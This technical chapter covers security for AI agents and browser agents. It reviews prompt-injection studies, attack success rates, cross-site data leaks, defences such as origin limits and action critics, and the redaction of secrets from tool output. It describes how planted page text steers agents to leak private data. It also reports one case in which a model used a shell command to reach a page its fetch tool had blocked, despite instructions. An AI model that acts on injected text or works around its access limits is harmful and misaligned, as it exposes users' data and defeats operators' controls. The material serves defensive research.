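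OpenAI says its rule is meant only to prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address it fetches. The rule doesn't guarantee that a page is accurate or free of hostile instructions. Rehberger adds that small leaks remain possible, because an agent's choice of which public page to load can itself reveal something. He suggests caching pages or refusing to load the same address twice in one session, which would make such leaks harder but not impossible. He also warns that OpenAI's developers might not apply the protection to every new feature.

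Anthropic's rule doesn't guarantee that a page's contents are safe either, since a search can return a hostile page. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk of data theft remains, and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. Developers can also limit the tool to certain domains or cap the number of pages it fetches, which is unlimited by default.

Neither rule restricts an agent's other routes to the internet. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that a near-final version of the model at least once used a shell command to open a page that its fetch tool couldn't, despite instructions not to. Fetch rules therefore need to be combined with network limits on the agent's other tools.

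### Why a logged-in browser is riskier

When a user logs in to a website, the site usually stores a cookie in the browser, and the browser sends it with later requests to show that the user is logged in. Trail of Bits found that agentic browsers reuse these cookies for the agent's requests. The agent can therefore read the user's email or bank account without a password.

In Trail of Bits' tests, manipulated agents read private data from sites where the user was logged in and sent it elsewhere. They could also log the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might then enter private information. Trail of Bits did not name the products because their makers declined coordinated disclosure.

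Browsers have long separated websites with the same-origin policy, which prevents a script on one site from reading data from another. An origin is the combination of an address's scheme (such as `https`), hostname and port number. The policy doesn't restrict people, who can copy text from one site to another. It also doesn't restrict an agent built into the browser, which can read a payment page, keep the text in its context and later type it into a form on a different site.

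*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In each test, the agent first handled private information on one page, such as a bank or pharmacy account. It then did a harmless task on a second page, where an attacker had planted instructions to copy the information onto that page. The main tests used artificial pages and invented personal data. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted.

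Wang and colleagues tested five systems, including Atlas and Perplexity's browser, Comet. Pooling their results gives violation rates of 66% for Atlas with GPT-5.5, 61% for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67% for Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each combination of browser and model had 150 runs, three for each of 50 pairs of sites, so the rate for any one pair is very uncertain.

In Atlas, 29 of 30 runs ended in a violation when the second page was a Google Form, compared with 12 of 30 when it was a GitHub page. A form's creator controls most of its content, while an attacker on GitHub can usually add only a comment or an issue.

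Leaks also occurred without an attacker. Some web pages display another site's page inside a frame. When the user asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise everything on such a page and write the summary into a text box on that page, it copied private data from the framed page every time. Wang and colleagues saw no violations when the agent visited the two sites separately and neither contained hostile text.

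### Separate profiles and logged-out browsing

The simplest protection is to give the agent its own browser profile, with no saved logins, cookies or browsing history. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's web tools in a separate browser instance or a small sandboxed browser engine. A manipulated agent then can't use the user's accounts or change the user's history.

This prevents the agent from doing anything that needs an account, such as reading email or placing an order with a saved address. Trail of Bits suggests that users log in again inside the agent's browser when a task requires it. Logging in again is less convenient, but it limits the agent to the accounts the user has chosen. A company could also replace the browser with a dedicated tool for each service, although an agent might then need dozens of tools and would still struggle with unfamiliar sites.

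A logged-out browser doesn't protect data that is already in the agent's context. In the spreadsheet task, a hostile page couldn't access the user's bank account, but the agent could still type the customer orders into a form on that page. A logged-out browser can also reach internal sites that require no login, so it needs the same network restrictions as a fetcher.

### Limits on which sites a task can reach

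Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the conversation, and each file would count as a separate origin. The list would determine which requests the agent could make:

| Origins in the conversation | Requests the agent can make |
| :- | :- |
| None | Any |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Two or more | None |

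The last row is strict because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output. Web search would be available only while the list was empty, because its results come from many sites and the search terms can leak data.

Under this rule, an agent doing the spreadsheet task would have to load the statistics office's page before opening the spreadsheet, because it could make no requests afterwards. The orders would be safe, but the agent couldn't return to the web to resolve a discrepancy. Tasks that move information between sites, such as copying a recipe's ingredients into a shopping basket, would be impossible.

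Google's design for Chrome allows such tasks. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two sets of origins for each task, one that the agent can only read and one where it can also click and type. In the shopping example, the recipe site would be read-only and the shop would be writable. Chrome would withhold from the agent any content from other origins, including advertisements and other frames inside a permitted page.

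A separate gating function determines which origins are relevant to the task. It receives no untrusted web content, so a hostile page can't directly influence its output. Any address the model composes must also be a known public one, a restriction similar to OpenAI's.

The first version tracked only the writable set, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before refining them. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, says that Chrome still limits the agent to relevant origins, but doesn't say whether it now uses the read-only set.

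Site limits reduce the number of places data can go, but they can't prevent a leak between two sites that are both part of the task. If the shop's page contained hostile text, the agent could still copy information to that page from any other page it was allowed to read.

### Checking and confirming actions

Chrome also uses a second model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, to check whether each action the agent proposes serves the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the web page, so text on the page can't manipulate it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the agent has to plan again and can return control to the user after repeated failures. However, a harmful click that looks like an ordinary part of the task could be hard to recognise from the description alone.

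Some actions also need the user's approval. According to Parker, Chrome's agent asks before it:

- opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as those for banking or medical information
- signs in with a password from Google Password Manager, which the model can't read directly
- completes a purchase, sends a message or takes another consequential action

The first check compares the site with a fixed list. The last check is less certain, because software has to recognise which actions are consequential, and Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause". Chrome also lists the agent's steps as they happen, and Berschadski says the user's browsing history marks pages that the agent opened in the background.

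Wang and colleagues propose a system, SOPGuard, that labels data with the web origin it came from and keeps the label when the model summarises or rewrites the data. If the agent is about to write the data to a different origin, the browser stops and asks the user to confirm.

In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero and added 2–6% to running time, without significantly reducing the agent's ability to complete tasks. But a transfer that the user approves doesn't count as a violation, so the result shows that SOPGuard caught the transfers but doesn't show that users would refuse the harmful ones. People who often move information between sites could come to approve nearly every request, as Claude Code users do. Confirmations are more likely to work if they are rare and show exactly what data will go where.

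### Attack tests on browser agents

Tests published in 2026 differ widely on how easily attackers can manipulate browser agents. Anthropic's attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 are among the lowest. Its test included ten attempts in each of 129 environments where the agent was certain to see hostile content. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models using extended thinking.

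| Model | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

With auto mode on, an attack must get past both a scan of tool output and the classifier that checks actions. The middle column measures the models alone, whereas Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic tested, always runs at least the scan. In an earlier browser test that Anthropic reported in November 2025, 1.4% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded even with improved safeguards. That test gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure progress precisely.

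In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) found that none of 140 hand-written multi-step attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. Saban argues that the headline rates of 42–98% in other papers often came from retired models or the weakest model in each test, and that the attackers had used automated optimisation to refine their text. The same two models were much easier to manipulate as coding agents, with success rates of up to 100%, so a good result in a browser is weak evidence that an agent's other tools are safe.

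Saban's explanation doesn't account for the results of Wang and colleagues, who also wrote attacks by hand. Those attacks often succeeded in Comet with the same two models. The tasks may explain part of the difference. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the agent already had the private data and the user had asked it to write something on the hostile page, so the attacker only had to change what the agent wrote, whereas Saban's attacks required several steps.

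Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested published defences on mock websites and let the attacker revise each attack up to ten times in response to the defence. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's goal, such as downloading a file or entering login details. On average, 91.87% of attacks succeeded across 10 set-ups for agents that work only from screenshots, and 91.99% across 11 set-ups for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

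These defences tried to detect hostile content, checked whether each action fitted the user's task, or gave the model extra warnings or examples. The results show that a defence can score well against a fixed set of attacks and still fail once an attacker learns how it works. They don't contradict Anthropic's results, because the study did not cover Anthropic's auto mode. A logged-out profile prevents the agent from acting through the user's accounts even if the attack goes unrecognised. A deceived agent could still download a harmful file or submit data from its context.

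## Redacting tool output before the model reads it

Operators need to redact tool output even if a broker keeps their own credentials out of the sandbox, because files, logs and databases often contain unexpected secrets. Podala Narasimha recommends that tools which read logs or system events remove keys and personal data before they return a result.

### Why a secret in the context is hard to contain

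The harness resends the context with each request, so the model's provider repeatedly receives any key that a tool has printed. Providers usually keep copies for a while. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a limit of 30 days for text sent through its API, with exceptions such as legal duties and enforcement of its usage policy. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Under the terms in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), however, OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses from eligible API customers after processing a request.

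Copies of secrets can also build up on the user's machine. Anthropic says Claude Code saves session transcripts as plain text in the home directory, for 30 days by default, so that users can resume a session. The sandbox doesn't block reads there by default, so an agent could find a key in an earlier session's transcript.

Other copies of a secret are harder to trace. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, list conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages as places where a single secret can end up. They work for Corvic AI, which makes a vault for agents' credentials, but they still recommend redacting logs as well as using the vault. Systems with several agents have more routes for leaks, and *AgentLeak* (2026) counts seven, including tool arguments, tool results, messages between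 agents, and memory that lasts from one session to the next. The agent frameworks it examined protected the messages and memory less than the routes out of the system.

Agents spread secrets by repeating them in their messages and tool calls. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) searched the logs of 45 real coding sessions and found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of them. Of the 1,326 log records with such strings, 654 were the agent's messages, 628 were arguments in its tool calls, and only 44 were prompts that a person had typed. Many of the matches may be harmless, since only 208 were high-confidence, and those came from five different tokens. All the sessions came from one developer using one product, so the figures show how copying happens more than how common it is.

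Prompt injection can also expose a secret in the context, since a hostile page that the agent reads much later in the session can contain instructions to reveal it. Companies often scan their code repositories for leaked keys, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that these scanners miss output that passes through an agent and is never stored in a form they can search.

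### How often agent skills print credentials

Two studies of agent skills, the packaged instructions and scripts that people download for their agents, seem to disagree about how often these scripts print credentials. A developer may print a login token while testing a script and forget to remove the print statement. This does little harm on the developer's own screen, but when an agent runs the script, the token ends up in the model's context.

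In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (April 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported on 17,022 skills from the SkillsMP marketplace. They first searched the skills' code and instructions for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in Claude Code inside a container with fake credentials, each carrying a unique marker, and watched where the markers appeared. Each skill ran three times on a normal task and three times with hostile text in the content it processed. Three reviewers then judged the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

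They confirmed 1,708 separate issues in 520 skills, of which 83 were malicious and 437 were careless. Debug printing and similar output made up 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills (73.5%). Those 1,007 issues were 59% of the total.

In November, Li, Guo and colleagues studied every skill on another registry, ClawHub, in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026). An automated search of the code flagged 2,511 skills in which a credential might reach the printed output. In 433 of them, the code near the print command also mentioned something like a key or a credentials file. The researchers read all 433 and confirmed 22 leaks. They also checked a random 100 of the other 2,078 flagged skills and found six more leaks, which suggests about 125 in that group.

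| | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Skills studied | 17,022, a random sample of SkillsMP | 48,682, all of ClawHub |
| How they confirmed a leak | Ran the skill, then reviewed it | Read the code |
| Skills that exposed credentials in output | 352 | 22 confirmed, about 125 more estimated |
| Share of skills | 2.1% | 0.3%, including the estimate |

The 73.5% is a share of issues, so it doesn't conflict with a finding that leaks are rare. Printing can be the most common way for skills to leak credentials even if few skills leak any. But the shares of skills still differ about sevenfold, and there are several likely reasons:

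- Running a skill reveals secrets that appear only at run time, for example in a service's reply. Reading the code can miss these.
- Li and colleagues counted a leak only if a real secret value reached the output. Chen and colleagues describe their category more broadly, and mention user IDs and service addresses alongside tokens.
- Of the 437 careless skills in the April study, 237 leaked mainly when they processed hostile text. The November count of leaks did not include a test of this kind.
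- The registries may simply contain different skills.

Nobody has applied both methods to the same skills, so the size of each effect is unknown. Either rate matters to someone who installs many skills. For 20 skills picked at random, the chance that at least one prints a credential would be about 34% at the April rate and 6% at the November rate. Chen and colleagues want harnesses to remove recognisable credentials from printed output before it enters the context, which would protect users even if a skill's author never fixes the mistake.

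### Precision and recall

A redactor can fail by missing a secret or by hiding something harmless. Two measures capture these errors:

- **Precision** is the share of the values it flagged that really were sensitive.
- **Recall** is the share of the sensitive values that it flagged.

Suppose a log contains 10 secrets and the redactor flags 12 strings, of which 9 are secrets. Its precision is 9 out of 12, or 75%, and its recall is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Low recall leaks data, and low precision damages the agent's work because the model can't use text the redactor wrongly removed.

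A high recall can still leave a poor chance of catching everything. If a redactor catches each secret with probability 0.99, and each catch is independent of the others, the chance that it catches all of 100 secrets is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

A redactor would need a recall of about 99.99% to have a 99% chance of catching all of 100 sensitive items. This matters most for credentials, because an attacker may need only one.

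In practice, a redactor's misses are rarely independent. If it can't detect a certain type of key, it will miss every key of that type, but it may miss none in a file where it can detect all the types. An operator should therefore test each type of secret separately instead of relying on an average miss rate.

### Ways to find sensitive values

**Known values.** If the operator has a list of its secrets, the redactor can search for those exact strings. This is fast and, for long random keys, almost never flags anything else. It can also work for personal data. A support system usually knows which customer a ticket concerns, so it can search for that customer's name. The method fails if a program has changed the value, for example by writing a key in Base64, a common way to encode data as text, though the redactor can search for common encodings too. The redactor should run outside the sandbox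 because it holds the secrets it searches for.

A regular expression is a pattern that describes the form of a value so that software can search for it. This works for email addresses, phone numbers and the keys of many services, which start with a fixed prefix. Context can make patterns more precise, for example by treating a date as a date of birth only if it follows "DOB". A pattern won't match a value that has been cut off partway, which is one reason to redact output before cutting it to length. Patterns also miss unfamiliar formats and can flag harmless lookalikes, such as a part number with its digits arranged like a US social security number.

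**Randomness tests.** A generated key looks more random than ordinary text, so software can flag strings with high entropy. The usual measure is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. The word "password" scores 2.75 bits per character, while a string of 32 different characters scores 5. This can catch keys in formats that no pattern covers. But file fingerprints and version identifiers also look random, and a coding agent's output is full of them. The test also misses most passwords that people choose themselves, partly because an eight-character string can never score above 3. Khan and K S plan to add entropy tests to their own scanner, which so far uses only patterns.

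**Name recognisers.** Names follow no fixed pattern. A named-entity recogniser is a model trained to label the people, places and organisations in a text. It can find names that nobody listed in advance, but it is slower than pattern matching and makes mistakes with unusual names and specialised vocabulary.

A language model can use a passage's meaning to judge whether it is sensitive. For example, it can flag a sentence about someone's illness that contains no name. It is the slowest and most expensive option. Operators who want to keep the text from outside providers also have to run the model on their own machines.

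Language models also miss secrets. In their study of skills, Li and colleagues tried using one to decide which of the 433 flagged cases were real leaks. Between 81% and 89% of the cases it picked were real, but it missed 5 or 6 of the 22 real leaks. They decided to review every case by hand. This test involved judging program code, which differs from spotting a key in a tool's output.

### Patterns compared with a name recogniser

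*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, November 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of adding a name recogniser to patterns. It tested four designs on 100 artificial resumes containing 900 personal details. One was Presidio, an open-source Microsoft tool that combines a recogniser with patterns. Two were hybrids that used a recogniser only for names and patterns for everything else. The faster hybrid called the recogniser directly instead of going through Presidio. All four designs also searched for the resume owner's name, which the system already knew.

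| Design | Personal details caught | Median time per resume |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 0.2 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 37.6 ms |
| Presidio for names, with patterns | 100% | 30.2 ms |
| Recogniser called directly, with patterns | 100% | 13.5 ms |

The patterns caught 88.9% of the details but didn't fully redact a single resume. Each resume contained nine details, and the patterns always missed one, the name of the person giving a reference.

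The recogniser adds little delay compared with the model. The median model call in the paper's data took 9.12 seconds, so even Presidio would add only 0.41%. Presidio also took about five seconds to load, so an operator should keep the redactor running instead of starting it for each tool call.

The 100% scores come from easy material. The resumes averaged 523 characters, shared one layout and used only ten first names, ten surnames and five reference names. Yashwant and colleagues expect all the designs to miss some details in real text. The designs hid none of the 600 skills, employers and other business terms that the authors had marked to keep. But they had first added a list of words the recogniser mistook for people, such as the "jack" in "pallet jack", and every new subject would need its own list.

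### Language models on harder documents

Redaction works much less well when the sensitive material isn't a name or a number. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) had language models redact 514 real essays and emails according to written security policies, such as a rule that financial terms must stay confidential. They had listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from the original texts, and they checked which ones a reader could still infer after redaction. The security score is the share of sensitive facts removed, and the utility score is the share of harmless facts kept.

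When the models masked sensitive words and phrases, they removed 36–52% of the sensitive facts and kept 73–85% of the harmless ones. When they rewrote the text instead, they removed more of both kinds. GPT-5-mini got the highest security score, 80.9%, after two rounds of rewriting, but it kept only 37.6% of the harmless facts. Newer models may do better than these 2025 models, but masking a company's name still won't help if the rest of the email makes clear which company it is.

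People also disagree about what needs redacting. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) marks up 200 documents, separating details that are always sensitive, such as API keys, from those whose sensitivity depends on context. A phone number, for example, is harmless in a public directory but may not be in a medical record. In a study, 85 participants redacted 89.4% of the always-sensitive details but only 47.7% of the context-dependent ones. Some participants redacted nearly all of the context-dependent details and others almost none.

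The benchmark's main measure, the R-Score, therefore gives no credit or penalty for leaving a context-dependent detail alone. In simplified form, it is

R-Score = mandatory details covered ÷ (mandatory details + penalties),

where the penalties are for hiding harmless text and for covering only part of a context-dependent detail. A redactor that covers 9 of 10 mandatory details and makes two small mistakes in harmless text scores 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75.

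Across 35 models, large models that edited the documents with tools had the highest average score, 0.71. The best small models, including OpenAI's Privacy Filter, scored 0.58. Small models are the easiest for an operator to run on its own machines. On the documents used in the human study, the large models averaged 0.81 and the participants' combined choices scored 0.77, so having a person redact the output would not guarantee a better result.

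These results suggest using different redaction methods for different kinds of sensitive data in tool output. Matching known values and patterns suits credentials, which have exact values and often a fixed form. A recogniser is worth adding if the output contains people's names. No current method reliably removes sensitive meaning from free text, so an operator with such text should limit which documents the tool can open.

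### What to put in place of a value

The replacement affects how well the model can work. Suppose the spreadsheet of orders has three rows, two of which belong to the same customer. The table shows four ways to hide the email addresses.

| Method | What the model receives |
| :- | :- |
| No redaction | `ana@ruiz.example, 40` / `ben@hill.example, 25` / `ana@ruiz.example, 15` |
| Deletion | `, 40` / `, 25` / `, 15` |
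| Label | `[EMAIL], 40` / `[EMAIL], 25` / `[EMAIL], 15` |
| Consistent placeholder | `[EMAIL_1], 40` / `[EMAIL_2], 25` / `[EMAIL_1], 15` |
| Realistic substitute | `kto@vane.example, 40` / `lum@oster.example, 25` / `kto@vane.example, 15` |

The model can add up the orders with any of these methods. If the addresses are deleted, however, it might report their absence as a fault in the file. A label avoids this mistake but hides that one customer ordered twice. With consistent placeholders, the model can still count customers and match their orders, and the harness can put the right addresses back later.

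It is hard to give each person a consistent placeholder. The scheme that Yashwant and colleagues used gives a full name the same placeholder in capitals and in lower case, but it gives the first name alone a different one, so a model could treat "Andre Kowalczyk" and "Andre" as two people.

Realistic substitutes keep the form that programs expect, so a command containing an invented password of the right shape stays valid, whereas putting `[PASSWORD]` in the middle of a database address may make the command fail. But neither the model nor the user can tell that the invented value is false. If the harness fails to restore the original email address, the agent may email a stranger, so invented contact details should use domains that can't belong to anyone.

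All these methods leave clues about the redacted value. A label reveals what kind of value it hides, and even deletion leaves the surrounding words. Replacing the customers' names would do little for their privacy if the next column contained their home addresses.

### Restoring the real value outside the model

An agent can often work with a value that it never sees. Anthropic describes a design for this in which the model writes code to copy customer contacts from a Google spreadsheet into Salesforce, a customer database. The MCP client, the part of the harness that connects to tool servers, handles the personal data in four steps:

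1. The code requests the rows, and the client receives them from the spreadsheet service.
2. The client replaces each name, email address and phone number with a placeholder, and keeps a table of the real values.
3. If the code prints a row to check it, the model sees only placeholders.
4. When the code sends the row to Salesforce, the client looks up the real values and puts them back.

The real data goes from one service to the other without entering the context. By default, the model sees only what the code prints or returns, so most rows would stay out of the context even without placeholders. The placeholders protect the rows that the code does output. Anthropic published no measurements of how well the client finds personal data, and any value the client missed would enter the context unredacted.

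Restoring placeholders in every tool call can leak the original values. An attacker can plant text that tells the model to send `[EMAIL_1]` to the attacker's site, and the harness will fill in the real email address. The harness therefore needs rules about which values may go to which tools. Anthropic notes that its design allows fixed rules about where data can come from and go to. In the example, the client could restore contact details for Salesforce but not for any web request.

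The harness also has to redact the second tool's reply. Salesforce might confirm the new contact by returning the real email address, which the client should replace with the same placeholder as before.

### SlotGuard

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) combines these techniques for agents that work with files and commands. Xia and Park built the tool after finding a credential in the logs of an agent session. A command had listed the running programs, and one program's full command line contained a key. The key was inside a longer shell expression, where many scanners would have missed it.

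The system runs on the user's computer, preferably inside the harness. It is designed for a model provider that does its job honestly but may keep what it receives. It works in four stages.

SlotGuard uses fast rules to look for file paths, email addresses, hostnames and many kinds of credentials. An optional small language model, which also runs locally, looks for sensitive file names and customer names. The model can only propose a passage, and SlotGuard checks that the passage occurs in the text before replacing it.

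**Replacement.** SlotGuard hides the private parts of a path but keeps the parts that help the model. For example, `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, so the model still knows that the file is a PDF in the legal folder. Credentials get invented values of the same format. To keep its placeholders for paths and names consistent, SlotGuard computes an identifier for each value v:

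identifier = HMACₖ(type of v, v).

HMAC is a standard function that turns a text and a secret key into a fingerprint. Each session uses a new key, so a value keeps the same fingerprint within a session but gets a different one in the next. If the fingerprint didn't depend on a secret key, someone could compute the fingerprints of all possible phone numbers and look for a match.

SlotGuard keeps a record of each protected value, which helps it recognise the value even when it is inside a longer string, changed or split up.

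When the model requests a tool call, SlotGuard checks that each placeholder exists, is of the right type and stays within the permitted folders. It then restores the real values before the tool runs.

Xia and Park tested for leaks by planting 852 credentials in 200 artificial sessions. Typed placeholders, which replace each detected value with a label and a code, left 23.5% exposed. The exposed credentials were all split across several places, and each session contained one. SlotGuard's invented values did no better alone, but none of the 852 credentials leaked when tracking was added. In a separate test with 9,229 file paths, SlotGuard removed all 20,814 characters they had marked as sensitive.

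They then measured how often four models completed 200 short tasks. The table compares SlotGuard with generic labels such as `PATH` and with typed placeholders based on the rules of VibeGuard, an open-source redaction tool.

| Model | No redaction | Generic labels | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98% |
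| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Another test asked the model to pick the right file in 160 items based on an existing benchmark of office work. Generic labels scored zero with every model, typed placeholders scored 27–37%, and SlotGuard scored 87.5–95%. The fast rules took about 14 microseconds per turn, and the optional language model took about 0.75 seconds. On 30 file names, the language model raised recall from 40% to 100% but lowered precision from 100% to about 83%.

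These results are promising, but Xia and Park tested their own system on workloads they had largely created themselves. They knew what kinds of secret the sessions contained, and real output would include others. They did not compare SlotGuard with commercial secret scanners, or test whether a determined attacker could work out the hidden values from the surrounding text. SlotGuard also failed to block one path to the administrator's login key in a set of 24 difficult inputs.

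The 2.5% for generic labels is also specific to this kind of task. Labels failed in the file-picking test because the harness usually couldn't turn the model's answer back into a real path. An agent that totals orders by region never has to return a customer's name, so labels would do it little harm. The stronger conclusion is that an agent that must act on a hidden value needs a replacement that the harness can reverse and its tools accept.

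### Scanning output for injected instructions

A harness can also scan tool output for prompt injection, which is text meant to direct the model, and then block that text or add a warning. This is a separate task from redaction, which looks for data the model shouldn't receive.

Anthropic says the classifier that inspects tool results in Claude Code and Cowork can be a small, fast model, separate from the one doing the agent's work. The company advises scanning results from trusted tools as strictly as web pages, because a GitHub connector that passes every security check may still return a project description written by a stranger. Anthropic also expects that harnesses will increasingly need to scan saved memory and instruction files when a session starts, because an injection in one of them would return in every session.

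A redactor and an injection scanner can't replace each other, because the redactor looks for private data and the scanner looks for instructions. The redactor lets through a web page's instruction to upload the user's files, and the scanner lets through a database password in an error message.

Redactors and injection scanners also fail for different reasons. A redactor misses formats it wasn't built to detect and values that a program has split or encoded. An injection scanner has to detect intent, which an attacker can phrase in many ways and rephrase after each failed attempt. It can also flag harmless text, such as an article about prompt injection that quotes an attack.

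Redaction limits what a successful injection can steal, since hostile text can't extract a password from a context that never contained it. But the agent may still have tools that can fetch the password again or restore it from a placeholder, so the limits on those tools must also be effective.

Both checks also miss false information. In the spreadsheet task, someone could change the population figure on the web page, and the false figure would reach the model unchanged because it is neither private nor an instruction.

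## Limiting the size of tool output

Even after redaction, a tool's output can be far too long for the model. If the spreadsheet script printed all 300,000 orders at 60 characters each, it would produce 18 million characters, or about 4.5 million tokens, which is more than four times the size of a million-token context window. A size limit keeps most of this text away from the model, but it may also remove a line the agent needs.

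### Why output needs a limit

Without a limit, a single command can fill the context window, and some harnesses then end the run. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 178 real requests from scientists in identical sandboxes. Of the 1,602 runs, 224 hit a context limit. Three language models judged the results, and none of those 224 runs was rated fully successful by a majority of the judges. The success rate for the 1,354 runs that stopped normally was 47.4%.

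These figures don't show that long tool output caused the failures, since a hard task can both fill the context and cause the model to fail. They do suggest that a larger window is an unreliable remedy. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 both had windows of 1,048,576 tokens, yet 52.8% of Muse Spark's runs ended early and none of Gemini's did. Brueckner and colleagues attribute the difference to how fast each model used up its window. Muse Spark's tool calls failed 26% of the time, and failed calls also add text to the context.

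Other harnesses summarise the history when it grows too long, a step called compaction, and carry on. Compaction can lose information that matters for safety. *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, reports that earlier summaries could drop a user's instruction never to write to a particular folder. OpenAI fixed this in September 2026. Long outputs trigger compaction sooner, which gives such errors more chances to occur.

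Long, irrelevant text may also make a model less accurate, though recent evidence from agents is thin. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes an August 2026 study by Lewis in which a harness shortened older tool results as the context filled. This roughly doubled the share of target tests that the agents' code passed when the context window was small, but made almost no difference when it was large. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from saving scarce space. Brueckner and colleagues found that runs with more input tokens scored lower, but they regard long input as a sign of a harder task.

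A limit also reduces how much private or untrusted text one call can bring in. At 60 characters a row, a limit of 30,000 characters lets through 500 of the 300,000 orders. The protection is weak, because a password or a hostile instruction fits on one line, and the agent can often ask for the next part.

### What a long output costs

The harness resends the context on every turn, meaning every request to the model, so the user pays for a tool output many times. Providers reduce this cost by caching text they have already processed, and commonly charge about a tenth of the normal price to read it again. If an output has n tokens and T turns follow it, its total cost is

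cost = n + T × n/10,

measured in token-equivalents, where one token-equivalent is the price of one new input token. An output of 25,000 tokens followed by 100 turns costs 25,000 + 100 × 2,500 = 275,000 token-equivalents. An output of 2,000 tokens costs 22,000.

| Output | Later turns | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 25,000 tokens | 100 | 275,000 | 2,525,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 10 | 50,000 | 275,000 |
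| 2,000 tokens | 100 | 22,000 | 202,000 |
| 2,000 tokens | 10 | 4,000 | 22,000 |

At $3 per million new tokens, the first row costs about 83 cents with caching and $7.58 without it. Most agents' costs are close to the lower figure. In Arjmandi's runs, 87% to 98% of input tokens came from the cache, depending on the harness and model.

A limit can also raise costs, because the agent may need another call to get what the harness removed. If the context already holds 60,000 tokens, rereading it on one more turn uses about 6,000 token-equivalents. Cutting an output from 25,000 tokens to 2,000 saves 253,000 token-equivalents over 100 turns, enough to offset dozens of extra calls. Cutting an output from 286 tokens to 143 saves only about 1,600, which is less than one extra call uses.

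### How long outputs usually are

Very long outputs are rare in coding work. *TurnCost* (Kumar, October 2026) analysed 56,164 tool outputs from 600 published runs by two coding agents, OpenHands and SWE-agent, each using two open-weight models. Across the four combinations of agent and model, the median output ranged from 118 to 286 tokens, and the 90th percentile ranged from about 750 to 1,260. The longest output was 33,494 tokens.

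More than half of all output tokens came from file edits, because the editing tool returns the changed part of the file. That text is hard to shorten safely, since it is the code the agent is working on. The long build logs that people usually cite as the reason to shorten output were in roughly the top 1% of outputs by length.

Kumar argues that shortening outputs addresses the smaller part of the cost problem. On a logarithmic scale, the number of turns alone accounted for 84% of the variation in cost between runs, while average output size accounted for 4%. The 10% of runs with the most turns cost seven times as much as the 10% with the fewest (a median of 168 turns against 36), despite having shorter outputs. Kumar considers removing unnecessary turns the more promising way to save money, because it also removes their text from every later request.

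The finding is useful, but it has several limits:

- Cost is a sum over turns, so part of the relationship is arithmetic. Kumar did not test whether agents could complete the same tasks in fewer turns.
- Variation between runs is different from share of cost. Tool outputs made up 66–74% of the growth in the history. Shrinking every output to a twentieth of its size, at no cost and with no harm, would have saved 48–60%.
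- The dataset left out runs that reached their turn limit or that the harness stopped early. An agent that kept rereading an enormous log would be in exactly that group.
- Both agents already limited long outputs, and SWE-agent's tools return short, structured results by design. The figures therefore describe what is left after somebody has dealt with much of the problem.

Kumar also calculated costs assuming nearly perfect caching, and closed models may behave differently. The results are a good reason not to shorten outputs that are already short. The cost calculation shows that a limit applying only to the rare huge output is still worth having.

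### An inconclusive test of a tighter limit

In August 2026, Arjmandi tested whether a tighter limit saves money, using deepagents, an open-source harness that normally cuts tool output at 100,000 bytes. Arjmandi lowered the limit to 30,000 bytes and ran each of two models once on each of 12 coding tasks.

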